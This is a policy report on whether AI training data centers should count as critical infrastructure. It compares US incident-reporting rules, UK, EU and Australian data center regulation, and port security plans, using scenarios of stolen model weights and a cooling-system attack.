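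The question about gaps is easier to answer. The rules that already apply to the campus set no minimum protection for model weights, and ordinary information technology companies have no similar asset. The advocacy group also cites the risks of distillation and of training-data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns. It argues that because many products depend on a few foundation models, one compromised model could spread flaws to every product that relies on it.

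A sector that includes inference would probably meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. The case for a sector limited to training would have to rely on the risk of theft, which the definition covers poorly.

### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed out

The same 2021 review also raised the possibility of adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy (industries that use biological materials and processes), but neither was added in 2024. A senior official said on the White House press call that space was "really a part of so many different sectors" that a separate one did not make sense at the time. DHS would keep managing it through a working group. On the bioeconomy, the official said only that the council of agencies that reviewed the question did not think it needed its own sector.

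Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the refusals to designate space and the bioeconomy support its case for AI. It says those two failed because other agencies already regulated them or because their risks were not unique enough, whereas AI has no comparable regulator and faces new kinds of attack. The argument about regulators is sound but limited. The official who refused space said the reason was that it runs through many sectors, and this applies at least as well to AI. Much of the group's report shows how deeply AI is embedded in finance, energy, defense and government.

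Agencies could still reconsider a sector or subsector after the refusals, the official said, without waiting for the review that Congress requires at least every five years. The next review is due about now, counting from the November 2021 report, unless the work for the 2024 memorandum restarted the five-year period. The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical infrastructure in 2024.

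### Is a new sector worth creating?

The strongest practical objection is that the government lacks the capacity to protect a new sector. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it." CISA, the agency most likely to lead, has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). A new sector would need a risk assessment, a plan and staff who understand AI clusters, and a presidential memorandum cannot fund any of them.

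The choice of lead agency would be contested. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the August proposal, told Johnson that CISA makes the most sense because it already coordinates across departments. Hayden predicted a turf war, and Johnson noted that Commerce and Treasury have taken more prominent roles under Trump. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that CISA had been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

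The 2021 review suggests choosing between eligible agencies by expertise, resources and the trust of the industry. Commerce has the government's AI testing center, so it may have an advantage in expertise. Industry trust is less certain, because after the June letter to Anthropic, an AI company would have to think hard before telling Commerce about a weakness in its data center. CISA has fewer ways to punish a company that reports a weakness, so it would be a weaker regulator, but companies would probably be more willing to report problems to it.

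Sectors would also overlap more. Under the August proposal, a gas plant built for a training site would belong to both the energy and AI sectors, and a large cloud provider would belong to information technology, communications and AI. Each sector has its own council and risk assessment. The companies would decide which meetings to attend, and in an emergency they might not know which agency to call.

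A subsector would avoid some of this. Election infrastructure has been a subsector since 2017 and has received cybersecurity services, physical security assessments and classified briefings as a result. In 2025 the association of the states' chief election officials wrote to DHS to praise the arrangement. An AI compute subsector within information technology would keep CISA in charge and give the companies their own council. Advocates may be asking for a seventeenth sector instead because it would attract more notice in Washington.

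Neither version would determine how well companies must protect model weights. The advocacy group seems to accept this, since it also asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines and to direct CISA to form a task force that would audit AI data centers and develop enforceable standards with the companies. Those measures would change more at a training site than the designation would. A 2011 study found that companies' own cost-benefit calculations mattered most in their decisions to invest in reducing risk, and that many infrastructure operators expected the government to bear the wider costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities. More meetings are unlikely to change how companies make these decisions.

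### The example campus after designation

Suppose the president makes AI the seventeenth sector, as the August proposal defines it, with CISA as lead agency.

| Layer | Sector today | After designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and building | None clearly | AI |
| Power supply | Energy | Energy, and perhaps AI for equipment that serves only the campus |
| Chips and network | Information technology; communications for outside fiber | AI, plus the existing sectors |
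| Operator | Information technology | Information technology and AI |
| Tenant | Probably information technology | AI |
| Model weights | No clear place | AI, by name |

The announcement would not immediately give anyone at the campus a new security duty. CISA would invite the cloud company and the AI company to help form a council, and either could decline. The developer, whose business is land and buildings, might not be invited. Over the following months, CISA would write a risk assessment for the sector but could not compel the companies to supply information.

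Companies that took part could benefit in some ways. A few of their employees might get security clearances and hear about the foreign groups most interested in model weights. CISA might test the cloud company's internet-facing systems for known flaws, if it had the staff. If an intruder copied the weights through the maintenance network, the companies could ask CISA for help, and the 2022 reporting law would be more likely to cover the AI company as well as the cloud company. But only their contract would determine whether the cloud company had to keep that network separate from the machines that hold the weights.

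## When would an operator have to report a cyber incident?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives certain companies 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident, but only once CISA's rule takes effect. There was no sign of the final version by early December 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). If the final rule resembles the 2024 proposal, the cloud company and the AI company at the example campus would probably both have to report a theft of model weights or a cyberattack that stopped training.

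### Who would have to report

Congress left CISA to decide which companies are "covered entities". CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), covers a company if it belongs to a critical infrastructure sector and meets either a size test or one of sixteen sector criteria.

A company meets the size test if it exceeds the federal small business limit for its industry. For most computing businesses, that limit is tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, so any company that can buy or rent $30 billion of chips is far above it.

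The sector criteria apply to companies of any size. One covers hospitals with 100 or more beds. For the operator of a training site, the most relevant criterion covers companies that knowingly provide information technology to the federal government. Another covers makers of certain sensitive software, such as programs that run with elevated privileges, so the maker of an AI coding agent with administrator rights on customers' machines might meet it. Defense contractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon also qualify.

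The cloud company belongs to the information technology sector. The AI company probably does too, but its lawyers could dispute that. Making AI a seventeenth sector might not settle the matter. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that the Act applies to the sixteen sectors in Presidential Policy Directive 21, which dates from 2013. Biden's 2024 memorandum replaced that directive, so a company in a newer sector could argue that the Act doesn't reach it. The developer has no clear sector and may be outside the Act altogether.

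A covered company has to report incidents anywhere in its business, even if the affected systems are not critical infrastructure themselves. This means nobody has to define the boundary of a training facility by counting megawatts or deciding whether two neighboring sites are one. It also makes the rule very broad. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate by Frank Balonis, of the security company Kiteworks, that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations.

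### What counts as an incident

In the proposal, a cyber incident is an event that actually jeopardizes an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. A failed attempt therefore doesn't count, and neither does a security test that the owner requested. Information systems include industrial control systems, such as the controllers that run pumps and chillers. A covered company has to report an incident that leads to any one of these results:

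- **Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability:** the company's systems or network suffer a substantial loss of any of the three.
- **Operational safety:** there is a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems.
- **Disruption:** the incident interferes with its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services.
- **Third-party access:** someone gets into its systems, or reaches nonpublic information in them, through a compromised cloud provider, another service or hosting provider, or the supply chain.

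The tests for disruption and third-party access have no minimum. As drafted, an hour-long stoppage or a single unauthorized login through a hosting provider could count.

### Deadlines and records

The 72 hours run from the moment the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, so the deadline doesn't begin while an intrusion is undetected. The U.S. Code bars CISA from setting an earlier deadline. The company must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack met none of the four tests. After its first report, the company must promptly send CISA any substantial new information until it notifies the agency that the incident is over.

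The first report would have to cover, as far as the company knows, which systems the attack affected and where they physically are, which flaws the attacker used, what defenses were in place, and what categories of information the attacker took. The company would also have to keep its records of the incident, including logs, network traffic and the number of bytes stolen, for at least two years after its last required report. The Act doesn't require it to create records it lacks, so a campus that never logged its outbound traffic would have no such logs to hand over and wouldn't have to start keeping them.

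### If a company stays silent

The Act gives CISA no power to fine a company for failing to report. If the agency has reason to believe, for example from press coverage, that a company hasn't reported a covered incident, it can first send a request for information. If 72 hours pass without an adequate answer, the director of CISA can issue a subpoena, a power the director can't delegate. The company has seven days to appeal. If it ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can sue in federal court, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. For government contractors, the proposal adds referral to the officials who can suspend or bar a company from federal contracts, which a large cloud provider might fear more than going to court.

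Companies also have a reason to answer CISA before it issues a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, government agencies generally may not regulate a company on the basis of information they have only from its report to CISA or its reply to CISA's first request, although they may draw on reports when writing new cybersecurity rules. CISA can pass information it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. This distinction has probably mattered more to AI companies than to most since Commerce's June letter to Anthropic.

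### First case: stolen weights, no outage

Suppose an intruder uses the cloud company's maintenance network to copy the AI company's newest weights, and every machine keeps running.

The AI company would have to report the theft. The intruder reached the company's nonpublic information through its cloud provider, which meets the third-party test, and copying the company's most valuable file is a substantial loss of confidentiality on any ordinary reading. The company could argue that the rented machines are not "its" information system, but that argument is weak because the company rents all of them and decides what runs there. Unlike California's law, the proposal would require a report even if the theft injured nobody.

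The cloud company would probably have to report too, because an intruder controlled part of its network and took a customer's data from its machines. It would have a slightly stronger case for not reporting, since the loss of confidentiality must be substantial and the company may know only about unusual activity on one maintenance account. If the intruder had come in through one of the cloud company's suppliers, the third-party test would apply to the cloud company as well.

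Each company has its own 72-hour deadline, so if the cloud company confirms the break-in on Monday and the AI company identifies the copied files on Friday, their reports could arrive days apart. The proposal doesn't require the cloud company to warn the AI company, so Fein and colleagues advise companies to require this in their contracts with suppliers. The AI company could authorize the cloud company to file on its behalf, but would remain responsible for the report.

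A technician who walked out with the weights on a portable drive would probably trigger the same duties, because the definition doesn't require a remote intrusion. The operator would have to report the theft only if someone noticed it.

### Second case: a cooling attack that halts training

Suppose attackers break into the cooling system's controllers. The pumps stop, the chips shut down to avoid overheating, and training halts for four days.

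Both companies would have to report. The cloud company can't deliver the computing it sells, and its operational systems have clearly suffered. The AI company can't train, which disrupts its business. It makes no difference that the attackers never touched the AI company's own software, since the proposal covers disruptions "regardless of cause" and gives a compromised cloud provider as an example. (A drone strike with the same effect would not trigger the Act, because it isn't a cyber incident.)

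If the cooling plant comes with the building and the developer runs it, the logs that show how the attackers got in are on the developer's systems. A developer outside the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors wouldn't have to report, so CISA could receive two reports of the outage without learning how the attackers got in.

### What the final rule could change

CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule on cyber incident reporting, and then a May 2026 target. It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10. Reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until December 30. The text is not public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley.

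| Fixed by the Act | Left to the final rule |
| --- | --- |
| 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | The date the duties begin |
| Only companies in critical infrastructure sectors | Which companies in those sectors |
| The basic types of incident | The exact tests and any thresholds |
| A duty to keep records | Which records, and for how long |
| Requests, subpoenas and court enforcement | The procedure for each |
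| An exception for similar reports to other agencies | How similar the other reports must be |

Both campus cases fit the types of incident in the Act itself, so changes to the rule are more likely to affect who has to report them. In June 2026 CISA held town halls on the proposed rule, and many speakers urged it to drop the size test. Without that test, the cloud company would still be covered if it sells to federal agencies, as the big providers do. An AI company with no federal customers might not be covered, unless its products met the software criterion.

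Congress told CISA to consider, among other factors, how likely a foreign country is to target a type of company, which gives the agency good grounds to name AI developers in its rule. It probably can't add them in the final rule, because agencies generally have to let the public comment on a change of that size, but it could propose an amendment later.

### Too many reports?

Many commenters thought the proposal covered too much, would cost too much to follow and overlapped with other federal requirements, according to CISA's summary as reported by Mascellino. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a government count of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements. Together they use 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three of the agencies accept another agency's form. An operator whose model weights were stolen might have to report to CISA, disclose the theft to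 investors and, if it is a defense contractor, notify the Pentagon separately.

Some town hall speakers also warned that the broad tests would flood CISA with low-value reports. CISA forecast more than 200,000 reports by 2033, at a cost of over $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). Spread over 316,000 organizations, that is less than one report each. The speakers may still be right, because a cautious lawyer will report anything that might qualify, and the disruption test as drafted gives little reason not to.

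To limit duplicate reporting, the government relies mostly on an exception in the Act. A company that must already send substantially similar information to another agency, on a similar schedule, doesn't have to report to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement to share the reports. But the proposal identified no existing rule that would qualify. Disclosures to investors seem unlikely to, since their deadline starts running only when a company judges an incident material. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The Act also created a council to harmonize federal reporting rules, though the U.S. Code gives it no new regulatory authority.

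Healey argues that harmonization will fail until agencies work out which decisions each report should inform. Reports of stolen weights would probably be most useful for deciding whom to warn. The Act requires CISA to review each report immediately and, where it can, send anonymized warnings. Anonymity will be hard to preserve when only a few companies have weights worth stealing. Some town hall speakers also worried that a collection of reports describing companies' defenses and unfixed flaws would itself be a security risk.

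### Voluntary sharing after December 11

Companies also share warnings voluntarily. The 2015 information-sharing law protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, with some gaps. The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

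A ten-year renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it because he wants a provision against government pressure on social media companies. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put the renewal in the annual defense bill. Only the House version includes it, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

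A lapse would not affect mandatory reports, because the 2022 Act has its own protections. Freedom-of-information laws don't apply to the reports, nobody can sue a company merely for filing one, and courts can't admit them as evidence. The same protections apply to voluntary incident reports to CISA. However, the bar on lawsuits refers to reports that conform to the final rule, so it's unclear how much protection it offers before that rule exists.

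The larger loss would be in sharing between companies. After a theft at the example campus, the AI company might want to send the intruder's network addresses and methods to other AI companies. Because these companies compete directly, antitrust protection matters more to them than to, say, two water utilities in different states. Sharing would still often be legal, but each company would have to judge the risk for itself.

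Experience since the first lapse suggests a modest effect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. The alliance's members already share routinely, whereas a group of AI companies would have little existing sharing to build on. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover distillation attacks.

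On December 7 the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies and encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies can make sharing easier, but only Congress can renew the protection from lawsuits.

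## What followed where data centers were designated in other countries?

The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia all give data centers some kind of infrastructure status. The UK began with a label and is still working on the law to support it, while the EU and Australia wrote data centers into statutes with duties and penalties. A training site would be treated quite differently in each, because the UK would select sites by size, the EU selects companies by industry and size, and Australia looks mainly at a site's customers.

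### The UK label

In September 2024 the UK government put data centers on its list of critical national infrastructure, alongside water, energy and the emergency services. The designation brought a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and help coordinating the emergency services after an incident. The designation set no security standard. As of March 2026 the UK still had no minimum requirements for data centers' cybersecurity or resilience, according to the government policy paper *Data centres*.

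The government has since offered operators help getting power, which they may value more. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets voluntary tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. "Strategic" sites that pass get quicker grid connections, and "exceptionally strategic" ones can use gas turbines or other on-site power while they wait, according to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Grid access is a key bottleneck in Britain, so the government has leverage even though the scheme is voluntary.

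### The UK Bill

Binding duties depend on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the government introduced it in November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it in June 2026. The Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords planned to return to the Bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the Bill becomes law, the duties will not apply until secondary legislation and new codes of practice are in place, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains.

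The Bill covers data centers with an IT load (equipment power, excluding cooling) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site solely for its own needs. The example campus is 1 gigawatt, a thousand times the lower threshold, and all UK data centers together have a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts.

A site that only trains models is therefore covered, even if no hospital or bank depends on it. The minister told a Commons committee that the thresholds were meant to catch the sites whose disruption would do the most harm (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)), though megawatts are a rough guide to that harm. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed letting the regulator also add smaller sites because of the customers they serve (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand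 Committee* (2026)).

Operators would have three months to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. They would have to provide basic details such as names and addresses. They wouldn't have to report their computing power or tenants, though ministers could add to the list later. Operators would also have to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Ofcom could demand information, enter premises, interview staff and order interim measures. *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026), by the law firm Kennedys, puts the maximum fine for the more serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

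An operator would have to send the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours. The operator would then have to tell customers likely to have been harmed, which the proposed US reporting rule does not require.

The Bill's definition of an incident is also wider than the American one. It includes events that "could have had" a significant impact, although Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words. It also covers serious interruptions with no cyber cause. The government's main example is the July 2022 heatwave, when two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed and took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. Unlike CIRCIA, the Bill would therefore probably require a report of a drone strike that stopped a data center.

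### Would the UK rules cover stolen weights?

Under the UK Bill, data theft would probably have to be reported even if the service kept running, and the duty would fall on the cloud company. Ministers wanted companies to report such theft when they set out their plans in 2025, according to Capacity Media's *New UK cybersecurity bill targets data centres, MSPs & supply chains*. The Bill keeps that approach by covering incidents that affect only the security of systems.

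At the example campus, though, the "data center service" in the Bill's sense is the building with its power, cooling and guards. The developer might well provide that service, which would give real duties to a company that US rules barely cover. The cloud company would be a digital service provider and answer to the Information Commissioner instead of Ofcom. If a thief entered through the cloud company's maintenance network, Ofcom might never receive a report, because the building's own systems would have worked normally.

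The AI company would be a customer entitled to a warning, but it is less clear whether it would have duties of its own. Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's "relevant digital services" included large language models and chatbots. In October the government proposed its own clause on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The Bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if a data center or energy company used its model.

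Other amendments, proposed by Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, would have let ministers take a power to shut down data centers if an AI system had helped compromise important computer systems and this created a catastrophic risk. Operators of AI training sites would have had to rehearse a shutdown and install the means to carry one out. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covered the peers' call for such a power in September. By then ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

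The UK government also wants the power to order companies, including data center operators, to stop using a supplier or remove equipment already installed. It could keep the supplier's name secret, according to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026). A training site might then have to replace its cooling controllers or network switches at short notice.

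### The European Union

The EU's main law here is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states must write into national law. It covers companies rather than sites, and generally applies to cloud and data center service providers with at least 50 employees or more than about €10 million in annual revenue. Large providers are "essential entities", which regulators can inspect without first having evidence of a problem.

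NIS2 requires ten kinds of risk measures, including backups, supply chain security, encryption, access control and staff security. A company must also protect the physical surroundings of its systems. Its directors have to approve the measures, oversee them and take training, and they can be held liable for failures. As a last resort, authorities can have the chief executive of an essential entity temporarily barred from managing it. (Two peers proposed personal penalties for executives in the UK Bill as well.)

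A company reports in stages, giving an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. For essential entities, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 covers the theft of model weights because it protects the confidentiality of data as well as the availability of services. Under an implementing regulation of October 2024, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. The regulation sets no minimum number of affected customers for this test, so a theft from the one tenant at the example campus would count.

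The site also does not need to have essential customers. The directive may not cover a developer that trains on its own hardware, because the preamble excludes in-house corporate data centers from the definition of data center services. Such a developer might still be covered if it sells access to its models online, which arguably makes it a cloud provider. A covered company's duties extend to all the systems it uses for its operations, including its training clusters.

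The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, deals with physical threats such as sabotage and floods. Member states had until July 17, 2026 to identify the critical entities in eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure entities from its main duties because NIS2 already covers them. In practice, a company named as critical becomes an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size, and a large cloud company is one already. A site that only trains models would probably not qualify anyway, because the test is whether an incident would seriously disrupt an essential service.

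Much of the evidence on NIS2 so far is about delay. Member states had until October 2024 to adopt laws implementing it. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 that November and sent a further warning to 19 of them in May 2025. Ireland was among the 19, which matters because several American cloud companies have their European headquarters there and so answer mainly to the Irish regulator. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

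The Commission estimated in 2020 that newly covered companies would have to raise their IT security spending by at most 22% in the first years. That is unlikely to be a serious burden for a company that rents out $30 billion of chips.

### Australia

In 2021, Australia extended its 2018 Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to data storage and processing. The Act covers a commercial data center if its operator knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to serve a government body, or to handle business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset, such as a power station. Business-critical data includes personal information about 20,000 or more people.

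The Act would therefore normally not cover an Australian copy of the example campus, because its only tenant is an AI company, but it would cover a far smaller data center that stored a state government's records.

Covered companies have several duties:

- **Register:** they tell the government who owns and controls the asset and how it operates, and report changes within 30 days. The register is not public.
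- **Risk program:** they keep a written program covering cyber, staff, supply chain, physical and natural hazards, and send the government an annual report that the board has approved.
- **Incident reports:** they have 12 hours to report a cyber incident that materially disrupts essential goods or services, and 72 hours for less serious ones.

The Act's reporting rules cover harm to the confidentiality of information stored in an asset, so a theft of model weights from a covered site would be reportable. The deadline would be 72 hours, because the 12-hour deadline applies only to incidents that involve disruption.

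The government's last-resort powers are the most unusual part. If a cyber incident threatens the country's stability, defense or national security and no other law can deal with it, the home affairs minister can authorize orders requiring a company to hand over information or take specific action. If the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to work on its computers directly. The prime minister and the defense minister must agree first. Microsoft and other technology companies objected while Parliament was considering the power, and Microsoft warned that outsiders who didn't know a company's systems could make an incident worse.

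The fines are small, with a maximum civil penalty of less than A$100,000 for a company that fails to report an incident. The regulator concentrated on educating companies in the first years and began to audit them more closely around 2024.

### How the three compare

| | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the duties | Bill still in Parliament | In force through national laws, many of them late | In force |
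| What brings a site in | Power of its computing equipment | The company's industry and size | The customers it serves |
| Site that only trains models | Covered | Covered if a cloud company rents it out | Not covered, unless the government adds it |
| Theft of weights | Probably reportable | Reportable | Reportable at covered sites |
| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 or 72 hours |
| Top fine | £17 million or 4% of global turnover | At least €10 million or 2% of global turnover | Under A$100,000 for an unreported incident |

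For a cloud company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the top fine would be $4 billion under the UK Bill and could be $2 billion under NIS2. Singapore instead chose licensing, and in October 2026 its parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of turnover, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

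### The example campus under Australian law

Australia's Act gives the government the strongest powers of the three, although its fines are the lowest. If the example campus stood in New South Wales, it would start outside the Act, but the home affairs minister could privately declare it a critical asset. The minister would first have to be satisfied that the campus was critical to the country's stability, defense or national security, and that public knowledge of its status would be risky. That risk might be hard to argue for one of the largest buildings in the state, but the government could also add the campus openly through the Act's rules.

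If the minister made the declaration, named the cloud company as the responsible entity and applied all three duties, the government would know who owned and ran the campus. No US rule requires anyone to report that information. The developer might also have to file details if it held at least a 10% interest in the asset. The AI company would have no direct duties.

The cloud company would have to assess the technicians who could reach critical equipment and deal with the risk of remote access to its control systems, so its program would almost certainly have to cover the maintenance network. But the rules' examples of material risk mostly concern stoppages, tampering and remote access. A program could probably satisfy the rules while protecting the model weights no better than any other customer's files.

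If an intruder copied the weights, the cloud company would have 72 hours to report it. The deadline would probably be the same if attackers stopped the cooling for four days, since a halted training run doesn't interrupt an essential service. The government could order the company to act only if it judged the threat to the country serious enough. A direct intervention could itself put the weights at risk, because the Signals Directorate's staff could be authorized to copy data from the machines that hold them.

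## How did ports come to need government-approved security plans?

A US container terminal can't legally operate without a government-approved security plan, but no US rule requires anyone at the example campus to show the government one. Congress created the requirement for ports in the Maritime Transportation Security Act of November 2002, a little over a year after the September 11 attacks. It left the details to the Coast Guard, the military service that also regulates shipping. By July 2003 the Coast Guard had published *Facility Security* (2003), an interim rule for port facilities, and terminals had to follow approved plans from July 2004.

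### What a terminal has to do

The rules, now in Part 105 of Title 33 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover a facility based on its activities, without an official having to name it first. A facility is covered if, for example, it handles certain dangerous cargoes, receives foreign cargo ships above 100 gross register tons, or receives vessels certified to carry more than 150 passengers. The Coast Guard counted about 3,700 covered facilities in 2024, with roughly 1,400 owners.

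The owner starts with a vulnerability assessment. Under the U.S. Code, the government is responsible for this assessment but may accept one done by the owner, and the Coast Guard's rules require owners to do it. The owner then writes a plan and sends it to the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer in charge of that area, who can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The Coast Guard estimates that about 10% of plans need revision. Approval lasts five years, and the government normally keeps the plan secret.

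Each terminal has a named security officer. Workers who enter secure areas without an escort need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a biometric card that the Transportation Security Administration issues after checking criminal records, immigration status and terrorism watchlists. Terminals hold a security drill every three months and a larger exercise every year. When the Coast Guard raises the national alert level, which has three steps, a terminal has 12 hours to carry out the extra measures in its plan.

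The Coast Guard says it inspects each facility twice a year. A terminal that has to depart from the rules must stop work or get permission to continue, and the Coast Guard can suspend its operations or withdraw approval of its security plan. Under the 2022 reporting law, CISA will be able to demand information but not close a facility.

### Adding networks to the plan

Congress first explicitly required ports' security plans to cover cybersecurity in 2018, and the Coast Guard first specified which protections they must include in January 2025. In August 2021, attackers reached a server at Port Houston through a previously unknown flaw in a password-reset tool, according to *Ports May Only Have Seconds to React to a Cyber Attack* by Wolski (2026), who was the port's information security officer at the time.

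The U.S. Coast Guard's new rule, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), took effect on July 16, 2025. Incident reporting began that day, and staff had to finish their first training by January 12, 2026. By July 16, 2027, almost nine years after Congress asked for cybersecurity plans, each owner must name a cybersecurity officer, complete an assessment and submit a plan for approval.

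The cybersecurity officer must be reachable at all hours, but can be the existing security officer and can serve several sites. The plan must cover fairly basic measures, such as multifactor authentication, an inventory of connected systems, and separation between office networks and those that run machinery. Owners must also monitor vendors' remote connections, and they remain responsible for systems that a vendor runs for them. A similar rule at the example campus would make the cloud company responsible for its maintenance network, no matter who ran it.

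An operator must report a serious incident "without delay" to the National Response Center, a federal hotline, unless it has already told the FBI, CISA and the Captain of the Port under a 2024 executive order. This is stricter than the 72-hour deadline that CISA has proposed for everyone else. An incident still under investigation counts if it could reasonably lead to serious harm, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

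The Coast Guard expects the rule to cost about $1.2 billion over ten years, or $139 million a year, spread over those facilities and about 11,200 vessels. It estimates that writing a facility's plan takes 100 hours and costs about $8,400 in wages. Several commenters thought the estimates were too low, and the Coast Guard raised some of them. Even if a plan for the example campus cost a thousand times as much, that would be 0.02% of the $40 billion spent on building the campus. The Coast Guard couldn't put a money value on the rule's benefits, according to *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System*, a short review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

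It is too early to judge the rule by its results, because owners still have seven months to submit their plans. Murray (2026), in *Cyberthreats Accelerate, Ships and Ports On Alert*, reported in December that attacks on ports and ships were rising. The Coast Guard set up a central office for maritime cybersecurity policy only this September (Lennon 2026, *Coast Guard Establishes Office of Maritime Cybersecurity Policy*). A compliance consultant quoted in MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026) said many vessel operators are putting off the work, though consultants have an interest in saying so.

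### The crane orders

The government moved much faster on ship-to-shore cranes. One Chinese company sells more of them than any other maker in the world, and depending on how a port sets them up, people can control, service and reprogram its cranes remotely. On February 21, 2024, President Biden signed an order finding that foreign cyber campaigns endangered US security, which let him use a 1950 law to widen the Coast Guard's powers over ports. The Coast Guard issued a directive to all owners and operators of Chinese-made cranes the same day, and a second in November.

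The full text of the directives goes only to those who need it. GAO's *Additional Efforts Needed to Address Cybersecurity Risks to the Maritime Transportation System* (2025) gives disconnecting the cranes from the internet as one example of what they require. The American port is responsible for doing this because the Coast Guard has little power over a manufacturer in China.

Coast Guard teams have examined more than 90 of the cranes at US ports and found problems common to industrial machinery, such as poor passwords and unpatched software, but no weaknesses unique to foreign cranes. The orders may still be useful, because a manufacturer with remote access could do harm later. But an order defined by the maker's nationality doesn't fix poor passwords on other cranes.

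The equivalent at a training site would be an order about Chinese-made cooling controllers or electrical transformers. An agency could issue one quickly if a statute gave it the power. The 1950 law covers vessels, harbors, ports and waterfront facilities, so it would not apply to an inland campus.

### What the audits found

The port regime has been better at producing plans and inspections than at checking computer systems. Coast Guard inspectors ask questions and look for passwords on display or phones plugged into computers, but they don't test networks. Officials told GAO that most inspectors are not cybersecurity experts. There were 428 facility inspectors, working in teams of two to four. At two inspections a year for each site, each inspector would take part in roughly 35 to 70 inspections a year.

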